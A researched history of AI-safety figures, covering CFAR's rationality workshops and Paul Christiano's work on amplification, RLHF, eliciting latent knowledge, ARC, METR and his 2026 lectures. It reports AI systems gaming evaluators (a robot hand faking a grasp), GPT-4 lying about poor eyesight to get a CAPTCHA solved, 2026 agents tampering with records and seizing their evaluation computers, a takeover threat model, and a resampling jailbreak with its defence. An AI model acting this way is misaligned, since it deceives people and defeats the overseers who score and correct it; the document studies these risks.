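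Armstrong's latest known research is more immediately practical. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to answer a forbidden request by sending it many times with random changes to spelling and capitalization. In *Defense Against The Dark Prompts* (2025), Armstrong, Gorman and two colleagues had a second language model check each request several times before it reached the chatbot. They reported that this stopped at least 99.8% of the requests that had previously succeeded.

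Shulman, who by then also advised funders, gave Wiblin a long two-part interview in 2024. They discussed how the economy, national security and government might change once AI could do almost all human work cheaply. The interview is his latest known substantial public work on the subject.

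## Anna Salamon and the teaching of forum methods, 2011 to 2026

In 2010, while managing the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows, Salamon wrote *Humans are not automatically strategic*, a post about why intelligent people pursue their goals so badly. She was replying to a forum member who had asked why people behave like a man whose only wish is to be the best comedian ever, but who prepares by watching re-runs of a Garfield cartoon.

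Salamon compared the comedian to an eight-year-old who fails a calculus test. Fear of success isn't needed to explain the child's failure, because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones. Similarly, most actions do little for any particular goal, and she guessed that neither evolution nor culture had pushed people hard enough towards the few that work.

She listed eight things that people do not do automatically, including asking what they are trying to achieve, deciding how they would know if they had achieved it, finding out how others did it, testing several methods and tracking the results, and checking that they really want the goal. A comedian who did these things, for example, would soon ask how working comedians had learned their trade.

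Salamon knew that the glass floor of a tall building would hold her, but she did not feel safe on it, and she thought she would have to walk across it many times before she did. If habits work the same way, understanding the list isn't enough, and people need practice as well as essays. One commenter complained that forum members preferred debating biases to the dull work of correcting them, and said an ordinary time-management book would help them more.

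The calculus comparison overstates the problem, because people can copy others who have succeeded, and schools and apprenticeships exist to help them do so. Experiments could show how much extra training would add, and Salamon and her colleagues later tried to answer that question.

### From training camps to a nonprofit

The first camp took place in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June 2011, with Salamon and Muehlhauser among the instructors. Its announcement, *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011), offered a week of exercises and a look inside the Singularity Institute. A nine-week "boot camp" followed that summer. One participant in the early camps recalled that very few people had come mainly because of existential risk and that many strongly doubted it.

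Yudkowsky, Salamon and Julia Galef taught three more camps between May and July 2012. The organisers dropped existential risk from the title of *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012), though participants could still talk to the institute's staff about where to give money.

Salamon and Galef founded CFAR the same year with Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch, and it took over this teaching. Salamon recalls in *What's going on at CFAR?* that Yudkowsky suggested the project to her, and that she wanted to give people working on AI risk a community where they would feel less cut off. According to the EA Forum, Galef was president until 2016, when Salamon succeeded her.

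Between 2012 and 2020, CFAR held about sixty events of four days or longer for nearly 2,000 people. At a standard workshop, about 25 participants lived in a large house with the instructors and volunteers for four and a half days. The fee was $3,900.

### What a workshop taught

Instructors taught small classes in which participants worked in pairs on problems from their own lives. Several techniques turned items on Salamon's 2010 list into exercises:

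- For a trigger-action plan, you attach an action to a definite cue, such as "when I sit down at my desk, I will open the draft before my email".
- To use your "inner simulator", you imagine that a plan has failed and notice how surprised you are. If you aren't surprised, you ask what went wrong and change the plan.
- In goal factoring, you list everything an activity does for you and look for a better way to get each item.
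- In a resolve cycle, you set a timer for five minutes and try to solve a problem before it rings.

Double crux is a method for two people who disagree. A crux is a belief that would change your conclusion if you changed your mind about it, and a double crux is a crux for both of you. Suppose Maya thinks her city should make its buses free, and Tom disagrees.

1. They agree on exactly what they are disputing, which is whether the city should abolish fares for everyone next year.
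2. Tom says that it would cost too much. Maya asks whether he would support it if the national government paid. He says no, because he doubts that free buses would take cars off the road, so cost is not his crux.
3. Maya says that free buses would help poor people. Tom asks whether cheap passes for poor people would satisfy her instead. She admits that they would, unless free buses also reduced traffic, so her crux is traffic.
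4. Both conclusions now depend on whether free fares would greatly reduce car journeys. Maya expects that they would, while Tom expects the new passengers to be people who now walk or cycle. Each confirms that they would switch sides if they turned out to be wrong about this.
5. They agree on what would count as a large reduction, say 5%, and look up what happened to car traffic in cities that have abolished fares.

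Maya and Tom turned a dispute about policy into a factual question they can investigate together. Each also had to tell the other what would change their own mind, which people seldom do in an ordinary argument.

The method works less well when a conclusion rests on several reasons and giving up any one of them would not change it. It may also uncover a difference in values. If Tom's real objection is that people who never take the bus should not have to pay for it, traffic figures will not change his mind. The method also depends on both people knowing why they hold their opinions, which they may not.

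### Measuring the results

In summer 2012, CFAR ran a small randomised trial. Staff decided at random whether to admit some of the applicants, surveyed both groups before the workshops and about a year later, and sent questionnaires to the applicants' friends. Those who attended gained in emotional stability and self-efficacy (confidence in their ability to solve problems). But the sample was small and the survey covered many outcomes, so some of the gains could easily have been due to chance.

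A forum member from the comparison group later complained that CFAR had never reported the results. Dan Keys, the CFAR researcher responsible, replied that staff had thought the study too small to be informative, and that not writing it up had been a mistake.

*2015 Longitudinal Study*, a larger study by Keys, had no control group, because a control group would have required CFAR to keep willing participants away for a year. Keys surveyed 196 people about a week before they attended a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015. Of these, 135 (69%) completed a second survey, on average 361 days after the first.

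Keys expressed each change as an effect size, *d*, the average change divided by the spread of scores before the workshop. A *d* of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd. Some of his results were:

| Measure | Effect size (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and finishing projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Finding that emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
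| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful new techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Self-efficacy | 0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| Solving a logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations about one's own thinking and habits | 0.02 | No |
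| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

The significant gains were all self-reported, and Keys trusted the two largest less than the others. Workshops taught people that they should plan for obstacles and that emotions should help them, so participants may have learned which answers sounded best.

The survey contained very little about reasoning, and Keys did not test double crux. In the logic puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she is not, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% of a different set of participants did, a difference that chance could explain. Keys also tested for three common biases, but he could not detect them even in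 people who had not yet attended, so he could not have detected an improvement.

People who gained nothing may also have been less likely to answer the second survey. If everyone who didn't answer had stayed the same, the largest effect would fall from 0.45 to 0.31. Keys followed up with nonrespondents from the last two workshops until 88% had answered. Their average improvement matched the whole sample's, so missing answers probably did not distort the results much.

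The lack of a control group is a more serious weakness. Keys argued that people of this age don't normally change so much in a year. Conscientiousness, for instance, typically rises by about 0.03 a year in one's twenties, not 0.24. He also found that people who answered after 15 months had improved no more than those who answered after six. If people had been improving steadily anyway, the later group would have improved more.

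Neither argument rules out that people signed up during a bad period and then recovered, because most of the recovery could have happened within six months. Keys asked CFAR's staff whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point. The five who replied disagreed, and their answers averaged 0.4 on a scale from −10 to 10. One forum reader suggested comparing participants with people who had wanted to attend but had a scheduling conflict. That comparison would have been better evidence than the staff's impressions.

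The study is reasonable evidence that participants thought they were doing somewhat better a year later. It is weak evidence that the workshop caused this, and almost no evidence about whether they reasoned more accurately. Accurate reasoning mattered most if CFAR was to help with a problem as confusing as AI safety.

### The turn to AI safety

CFAR had described itself as "cause-neutral", meaning it did not favour one way of doing good over another. On 3 December 2016, Salamon announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (2016) that CFAR would concentrate on AI safety. She hoped the change would do for CFAR what Muehlhauser's reforms had done for the Singularity Institute.

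Salamon wanted to reach, among others, effective altruists choosing careers and "rationality geeks" who wanted to learn to think well about subjects as difficult as AI safety. She summed up the approach in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* as "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". A Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts given as probabilities, so the slogan meant helping people form accurate beliefs instead of spreading CFAR's own.

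The two aims were hard to combine. Zolayvar (2016) began a discussion the same month with *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*. In it, Salamon offered the wording "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" and admitted that she had not found a clear way to put it. A donor commented on the announcement that he would probably stop giving. He thought that staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI would be tempted to teach only methods of reasoning that supported that worry. Another commenter proposed leaving CFAR as it was and starting a separate organisation for AI safety.

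CFAR also worked with MIRI to run the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which brought in people with mathematical or programming skills to study alignment and practise CFAR's techniques. The two organisations later held workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). In the discussion of *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (Salamon, 2025), a former staff member described these workshops as part of an extended job interview for MIRI, which the website stated openly. Most or all participants had passed a technical interview beforehand.

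AIRCS was a strange kind of interview because about a quarter of the programme was Circling, a group exercise in which people talk about their feelings towards one another. The staff member recalled that it could feel callous to spend days in deep personal conversation with someone and then quickly decide in a staff meeting that they weren't good enough. He knew of no participant whom the staff had exploited or mistreated, and he thought most had a good experience whether or not MIRI hired them.

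### Education or recruitment

The case for recruiting starts with the field's small size. Salamon estimates that about twenty people worked on AI risk in 2008, doing the equivalent of five full-time jobs, so five full-time recruits would have doubled the effort. She recalls that some participants moved to the Bay Area to work at MIRI and others helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI and other technologies. CFAR told donors that its workshops had prompted many people to move to the Bay Area or go into AI safety.

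That claim comes from an organisation raising money, and it is not a count. The attendance figure of nearly 2,000 is no substitute, because most attendees did not come for a job in AI safety. When someone did take such a job, the workshop's contribution is hard to judge. People who had passed a technical interview for an AI safety workshop were already interested and able, and some would have entered the field without it.

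Salamon herself has since made many of the criticisms of the old workshops. Most of CFAR's donations before 2020 came from people worried about AI, largely because it recruited for MIRI. She was frightened about AI all the time, and she paid most attention to participants who might do good safety research, give money or spread the group's ideas. She was too tired to take much interest in people who knew things she and her colleagues did not. CFAR presented its instructors as having knowledge to pass on, and many participants came expecting the instructors to make them more rational.

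She thinks this encouraged deference. Participants who get used to trying odd things with their minds because an instructor says it will help with AI may later do the same for a cult leader. This objection is especially serious for a school of reasoning, whose students should be learning to judge such claims for themselves. A former participant said CFAR had helped many people, including him, but agreed that it had often damaged people's thinking because it did not let newcomers help decide what the group believed.

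Duncan Sabien, who directed CFAR's curriculum and wrote its handbook, went further, saying that some staff had put their own plans ahead of participants' interests, often without telling them, and that he would discourage friends and family from attending. He thought this had not been a problem for at least 95% of participants. Salamon denied that staff had neglected their duty to individuals and said she had generally told participants when she hoped to recruit them.

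Sabien gave no specific incidents, saying he was not free to, so outsiders can't judge between the two accounts. But Salamon's own criticisms do not depend on his being right. Another commenter pointed out that even an instructor who openly admits to recruiting has a reason to favour likely recruits. The AIRCS workshops were less open to this complaint than the ordinary ones, because everyone there knew that MIRI was hiring, whereas participants in the ordinary workshops had paid for a course.

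Readers also asked about psychosis. Salamon knew of two people, out of about 1,800, who had full manic or psychotic episodes during or soon after a workshop, and of one who had an episode after CFAR accepted them but before they attended. She did not say how many accepted people were waiting to attend, so the two rates can't be compared. She has also acknowledged harming some people, mostly outside the ordinary workshops, by pressing them about their motives when they were already desperate to be useful to AI safety.

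### Workshops since 2022

Salamon changed her mind about CFAR's methods in 2020, and the pandemic interrupted its workshops. CFAR held four workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, which *Applications are open for CFAR workshops in Prague this fall* (2022) described as experimental. Kingsley (2025) recounts in *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* that several instructors taught a short programme at a summer camp in June 2025, and that its success encouraged them to plan full workshops again.

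CFAR ran a workshop in California in November 2025 and another near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. In June 2026, Kingsley and pregreene's *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* announced a third, to be held in the San Francisco Bay Area from 30 September to 4 October.

The new workshops are the same length as the old ones, and about two-thirds of the classes are familiar. Most of the new material is about applying techniques without overriding feelings and habits that a person doesn't fully understand. Fees range from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, and participants can ask for a refund if, two weeks after returning home, they don't think the workshop was worth it. CFAR advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to come. All the instructors now work part-time, partly so that they can consider closing CFAR without fearing for their livelihoods.

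Salamon no longer raises money for CFAR by arguing that it helps with AI, or designs its workshops to recruit for AI safety. She wants participants to try a technique because it makes sense to them and to drop it if it doesn't help. At the November workshop, participants spent three and a half hours taking turns of about ten minutes to work on a project of their choice with a partner's help. Similar sessions had once left many people feeling hurried or attacked, but participants rated this one highest of all the activities. The ratings are encouraging, but they come from one workshop's exit survey, and the harms Salamon describes would take longer to appear.

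CFAR may not be able to cover its costs this way. It missed its latest fundraising target, though donations helped pay for the 2026 workshops. If the new approach can't support itself, Salamon plans to close CFAR rather than return to the old one.

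## Paul Christiano from forum posts to training methods and oversight, 2010 to 2026

Dai's decision theory required a complete statement of what people care about, and Armstrong and Mindermann later showed that a program can't recover one from behaviour alone. Christiano has been looking for a way around this problem since 2012. His usual approach is to define good behaviour by what people would conclude if they had more time and more help.

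In his 2010 forum post *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano proposed containing an AI with bad goals by running it under a kind of encryption that lets a computer calculate without decrypting anything. The people running it would decrypt only an answer they could check, such as a mathematical proof. By 2012, he was trying to specify a good goal for an AI.

### A goal that nobody could compute

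Bostrom used the term "indirect normativity" for proposals that don't list an AI's values. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of telling the AI to follow what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. In 2004, Yudkowsky had already proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He did not say how to write this as a program.

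Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the idea exact. His definition has three stages:

1. Researchers collect very detailed data about how one person responds to what they see and hear. They define the person mathematically as the simple program that best predicts the data.
2. They describe an imaginary room in which this simulated person has unlimited time and a computer of unlimited power. The person can study anything and run copies of themselves as colleagues.
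3. Eventually the person writes down a utility function that covers every way the world might go, and the AI's goal is to maximise it.

Nobody runs the simulation, which would need far more computing power than exists. The AI treats the result as a mathematical fact it can guess at, as it might guess a digit of pi that no computer could calculate. It could guess quite early that people who had thought for a thousand years would still object to being killed, and leave harder moral questions until it knew more.

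Christiano didn't think this solution was adequate. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first exact statement of a goal that would not obviously end terribly if a machine pursued it without restrictions. One weakness is that the simplest program that predicts the data in the first stage may not be the person, and everything afterwards depends on that program. The AI would also have the reasons to gain power that Omohundro described.

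Forum members disagreed about the approach. One commenter liked it because it required fewer assumptions about what morality is than rival approaches did, according to the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*. Another thought Christiano was on the wrong track, in *an argument against indirect normativity*, and added that one danger, a distant agent blackmailing the AI, would apply to many other designs too.

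Christiano applied the same reasoning to decision theory, the forum's favourite subject. If an AI can estimate what people would conclude about values, it might also estimate what they would conclude about rational choice, and its builders would not have to settle decision theory first. In *Indirect decision theory*, he still saw some reason to study the subject but thought the case for it was weaker than people often assumed.

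### Amplification

In 2014 Christiano turned his attention from an AI's goals to its individual actions. He imagined an AI that always takes the action its overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. Such an AI need not resist correction, because an overseer would rate disabling the off switch poorly. But overseers don't have time to consider every action at length, and a very capable AI might propose actions that its overseers could not understand.

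From about 2016, Christiano developed amplification, which gives the overseer copies of the AI as assistants. Suppose a village has to choose between two water pumps. Ruth, the overseer, has 15 minutes and a model that can answer only simple questions.

1. Ruth splits the problem into smaller questions: how much water the village needs on the driest day, how much each pump can deliver, and what each will cost over ten years.
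2. She puts each question to a separate copy of the model. The copies report that both pumps deliver enough water. Pump A costs $4,000 plus $700 a year to run, or $11,000 over ten years, while pump B costs $7,000 plus $350 a year, or $10,500.
3. Ruth puts the answers together and recommends pump B.
4. The programmers save the original question and her final answer. They do the same for thousands of other questions and train the model to give such answers directly, without the intermediate steps.
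5. Ruth starts again with copies of the improved model. One copy can now choose a pump by itself, so she can take on a harder question, such as how the village should divide its budget between water, a clinic and a road.

The training in step 4 is called distillation. The model learns to imitate Ruth with her assistants, who together are more capable than either Ruth or one copy of the model. If the training worked perfectly and the programmers repeated it many times, the model would answer as an enormous hierarchy of people would, in which each person thought for 15 minutes and could pass questions to people at the next level down. If everyone asked three questions, the tenth level below Ruth would contain 59,049 people. This hierarchy is the imaginary room of 2012 in a form that programmers can begin to build.

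Small errors could ruin the result. If an answer depends on 40 smaller ones and each has a 99% chance of being right, all 40 will be right only about 67% of the time. Suppose Ruth puts each question to three copies and takes the majority answer. If the copies' mistakes were independent, the chance that all 40 are right would rise to about 99%, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

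Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). They used five small computing problems, including finding the shortest path through a network, and had a program instead of a person break the problems into parts. The model learned to solve them nearly as well as one trained on correct answers, though it needed somewhat more training. Each problem had a known way to divide it, which a question about ethics or politics may lack.

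The same year, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a related method called debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers and a person judges. Finding a flaw in a plan may be easier than judging the whole plan, so each AI helps the judge by attacking the other's case. In their experiment, a program tried to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

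In 2012, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people can follow the reasons for a plan they could not have devised themselves. Amplification and debate both address this question. Christiano hopes people can follow the reasons if somebody breaks them into small enough pieces, but Dai doubted this.

### Dai's objections

Dai and Christiano argued about amplification for several years in posts and comments. One of Dai's main objections was that philosophical judgement might be lost when people divide a question into small parts. A skilled translator can tell that a sentence sounds wrong without being able to say why, because the knowledge comes from years of reading rather than rules. If many people each see only a few words of the text and follow instructions, none of them can use that knowledge. In philosophy, too, people sometimes recognise a bad argument before they can explain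 the fault, and nobody has written down a method for making philosophical progress that others could carry out in pieces.

Christiano hoped that dividing work among people and their assistants would not limit what the group could eventually figure out. A person with enough paper can carry out any calculation, even if they can hold only a little of it in mind at once, and he thought reasoning might be similar once the group passed some threshold of ability. For skills that came from experience, the group could examine the same experience and look for the explanation that fitted it best. This is a conjecture, and the small computing problems used in 2018 do not test it. Even if it is true, it might not help, because a simple judgement could take millions of steps once divided.

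Dai's other main objection was that people are themselves unreliable. An image classifier can fail badly on pictures unlike those in its training data, and an attacker can design a picture to fool it. Dai argued in 2018 that human values may have the same weaknesses. People formed their moral judgements in a narrow range of circumstances, and they may approve of things they should not if they suddenly gain enormous power or hear an argument that a superhuman persuader designed for them. An AI that faithfully follows human approval would then act on the mistake. It could even cause the mistake without ill intent, by offering people new choices faster than they could think about them.

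Showing each person only a little information would help with this, because it is harder to manipulate someone with a short, simple message than with a whole document. But it makes the first objection worse, since Ruth may not understand what she is approving if she reads only fragments.

Christiano replied in part by narrowing what he was promising. He used "alignment" to mean that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. By this definition, an AI that tries to help but gets a philosophical question wrong is still aligned, and he thought researchers should work on such mistakes separately. He also didn't think the first AIs had to settle what is good. He thought they needed to leave people in control, keep them well informed and avoid manipulating them, so that people could keep thinking about philosophy at their own pace. He expected an AI that was roughly disposed to accept correction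 to help its makers find and fix its remaining faults, so the first version didn't have to be perfect.

Dai doubted that people would get to think at their own pace. He expected AIs trained on human evaluations to improve fastest at work that people can check, such as engineering, and more slowly at philosophy. People would then face moral choices raised by new technology before they were ready to make them. Separating the problems makes each easier to study, as Christiano wanted, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will solve the second one in time. Neither man persuaded the other, and no experiment so far has come close to settling the disagreement.

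### Learning from comparisons

While developing amplification, Christiano also worked on the simpler question of how to train an AI on human judgement at all. Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it a numerical reward for good results. Somebody has to write the rule that calculates the reward, which is easy for winning at chess but very hard for tidying a room.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind learned the rule from people's choices instead. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), repeats three steps:

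1. The program tries things out, and the computer records short clips of what it does.
2. A person watches two clips at a time and picks the better one. They can also call the clips equal or say that they can't compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip. The program then trains to get as much of this predicted reward as it can.

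The third step needs a formula that connects rewards, which nobody observes, to choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total predicted rewards of the two clips. The probability that the person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The predicted chance that a person chooses a clip depends only on the difference between the two clips' rewards. If the rewards are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being chosen. If the first clip's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made become more probable. When a person picks a clip that the model gave only a 27% chance, the adjustment raises that clip's reward and lowers the other's. Christiano and his colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limited how much a single careless answer could distort the rewards.

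To demonstrate the method, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, a task with no ready-made reward. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat the move from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. At two seconds each, the 1,800 clips the person saw would total only an hour, while the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, so the reward model had to score almost all of the robot's behavior. A reward rule that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less graceful backflip.

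Other tests compared RLHF with ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward. On a set of simulated robot tasks, RLHF performed nearly as well with 700 human comparisons. On Atari games, it used 5,500 comparisons, and its results varied more from game to game.

A failure in training a simulated robot hand mattered more for later debates. The researchers wanted the hand to grasp an object while evaluators watched through a camera, but it learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this case by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. But the training had rewarded the hand for looking successful to the evaluator, and RLHF has no general protection against that. Amplification was supposed to provide that protection by giving the evaluator enough help to see what was really happening.

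OpenAI researchers, including Christiano, soon applied RLHF to language models. In 2019 and 2020 they used people's comparisons to train models to write in a given style and to summarise posts and articles. A model trained only to continue text may respond to a question with more questions. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in early 2022, people first wrote examples of good answers for the model to copy, then ranked the model's own answers to train a reward model. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by nearly the same method and released it in November 2022, and other companies trained their assistants in similar ways.

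### Whether RLHF sped up AI

RLHF made language models useful to ordinary customers, which may also have brought money and competition into AI sooner than people concerned about safety wanted. Several forum members made this criticism after ChatGPT's success. In an autumn 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked Christiano whether he regretted inventing RLHF.

Christiano had answered the charge in January 2023, in the post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He accepted that the work had sped up AI somewhat but thought the effect was small. He argued that companies could have achieved most of the commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought holding it back would have had a downside, because people would have underestimated language models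 for longer and progress would have been more sudden once they noticed what the models could do.

His case for the benefits depended on the methods that would follow. Amplification and debate also have to train a model on human judgements, so researchers could not test them seriously until the simple version worked. He thought it was hard to make progress on the difficult parts of alignment before anyone had implemented a basic solution.

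The evidence on speed is mixed. The InstructGPT experiments partly support Christiano, because models that only imitated good answers also improved a great deal on plain GPT-3. But BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, has said RLHF made the public release of chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. An advantage over one competitor is compatible with Christiano's claim that others would have caught up. Still, even a delay of a year or two would matter to someone who believes safety research is short of time, and nobody can know how long the delay would have been.

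The benefits have been smaller than he hoped. Researchers later studied assisted oversight, but companies released products using the basic method years before anyone knew whether the stronger ones worked. Christiano told BetaKit in October 2026 that RLHF is extremely difficult to scale and will probably break down at some point.

### The Alignment Research Center and METR

Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In December 2021, he wrote ARC's first major report with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. It described the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, which they called eliciting latent knowledge.

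Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It controls the locks and other machinery and can predict what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. A thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI has to account for the photograph to predict what the camera will show, but a person watching the screen sees a diamond and thinks it is safe.

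The obvious remedy is to train a second program, a "reporter", to read the AI's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can train it only on cases where they know the right answer. A reporter could get all of those cases right either by translating what the AI has computed about the vault or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. The two methods give different answers only in the cases where the reporter is most needed, when the camera fools the person.

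Simplicity doesn't reliably pick out the right reporter, because predicting a person's beliefs might be easier than translating the calculations of an AI very unlike a person. Armstrong and Mindermann had found the same kind of difficulty with preferences. ARC ran a public contest for solutions in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. It paid $274,000 in prizes, mostly for ideas that ruled out some bad reporters, but nobody solved the problem.

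ARC then moved towards a more mathematical question. Christiano wanted a kind of argument, less strict than a proof, that would explain why a neural network behaves as it does. If people had such an explanation for the AI's normal predictions, they could check whether it still applied when the camera showed a diamond. Christiano and Wiblin describe ARC's work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods completely fail. Christiano puts its chance of success nearer to 10% than to 50%.

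A second group at ARC, led by Beth Barnes, did much more practical work, testing whether new models had dangerous abilities. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team checked whether early versions could acquire resources and copy themselves to other computers without help, and found that they could not do so effectively. In one exercise, however, the model got a freelance worker to solve an online test meant to keep out machines. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight.

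The team became an independent nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in December 2023. METR tests what models can do, while ARC studies why they behave as they do, and companies could use METR's results immediately. In 2023 Christiano also urged AI companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, in which a company says in advance which dangerous abilities would require it to strengthen its precautions or stop. Such policies need tests like METR's to determine whether a model has those abilities.

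### In government and on OpenAI's board

In April 2024 the US government appointed Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), his job was to design and run tests of advanced models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security, and to advise on reducing the risks.

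A month earlier, VentureBeat had reported that some NIST employees opposed the appointment and had threatened to resign. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity. The report relied on unnamed sources, so readers could not tell how many people objected. The worry had some basis, because a standards agency depends on companies and scientists trusting its impartiality. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy and had been a trustee of Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute would test. But he was one of very few people who had both invented a major training method and set up an organisation to test models from outside.

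He held the post until 2026 and remains an adviser to the institute, which is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. He also attends board meetings of OpenAI's commercial arm as a non-voting observer, Raj reports.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it acted well. He asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify, and said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices.

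Christiano now advises the government body that evaluates advanced models and sits on the board of a company that makes them. This gives him unusual access to both, but it also makes independent checks more important, as his remark about verifiable results implies.

### The Hinton Lectures

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety, in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He spoke for himself, not OpenAI. He defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

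The first lecture explained why programs might end up in conflict with the people who wrote them. When developers penalise a model for cheating to get a high score, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. His main example was from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said the agents tampered with records and attacked the platform to get a good mark. They eventually controlled the computers that ran their own evaluation.

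Christiano thinks an attempted takeover would follow nearly the same course. An agent with a very hard task may get the best score by seizing control of whatever assigns the scores. People would normally take back control and correct the scores, so a more capable agent would have a reason to stop them. In July the agents did not treat people as obstacles in this way or try to gain more control than they needed.

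Like the agents of 2026, the robot hand of 2017 had learned to satisfy its evaluator without doing the task, but only the agents could reach the system that judged them. It is less certain that this access would lead to a takeover. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, largely agrees with Christiano but points out that an AI might stop caring about further control once it had its reward, or might decline to go further because of the risk. People might also notice in time. Christiano replies that today's safeguards, such as using weaker models to supervise stronger ones or reading a model's written reasoning, have not yet been shown to work. The first of these is related to his own amplification method.

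In the second lecture he argued that AI systems might soon be capable enough to succeed. He cited a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours each. AI systems had done fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier, and about 40% by November. He also said that AI had contributed more to mathematics in October than mathematicians had in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning.

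Machine learning could progress more slowly than mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, while a new training method needs experiments on expensive hardware. According to BetaKit, Christiano accepted that machine learning was messier and short of computing power, but pointed out that AI companies were putting far more money and effort into it. He also relied on data that outsiders can't examine. Three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing private records and reached a conclusion similar to his about the pace of progress, but they could not publish what they saw.

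The third lecture covered remedies: more openness about risks, shared safety standards for companies, international agreements, and slower development. Christiano was more specific in an interview with Patel published on 16 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. If a company developed a dangerous method and then slowed down for safety, a rival could steal the method and go ahead without precautions. He said that unsophisticated intruders had recently got far enough into OpenAI and Anthropic to copy most of their work on algorithms. Better security would take months, possibly six to 12.

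He admitted that few people share this view. thezvi accepts that theft would be serious but thinks people worry far too much about rivals overtaking American companies during a pause. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* (2026) reports that the AI researcher and author Gary Marcus expects AI to worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible way for it to wipe out humanity soon. Marcus and Christiano disagree less than it seems, because a takeover in Christiano's sense need not kill everyone.

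### How his estimates changed

Christiano has given numerical estimates for several different events, which newspapers sometimes treat as one. In April 2023 he published a list of these estimates in a post called *My views on "doom"*. In the interview with Patel later that year, he added dates for an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures most of its energy.

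| Date | Event | Period or condition | His estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover | At any time | 22% |
| April 2023 | Most people die | Within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
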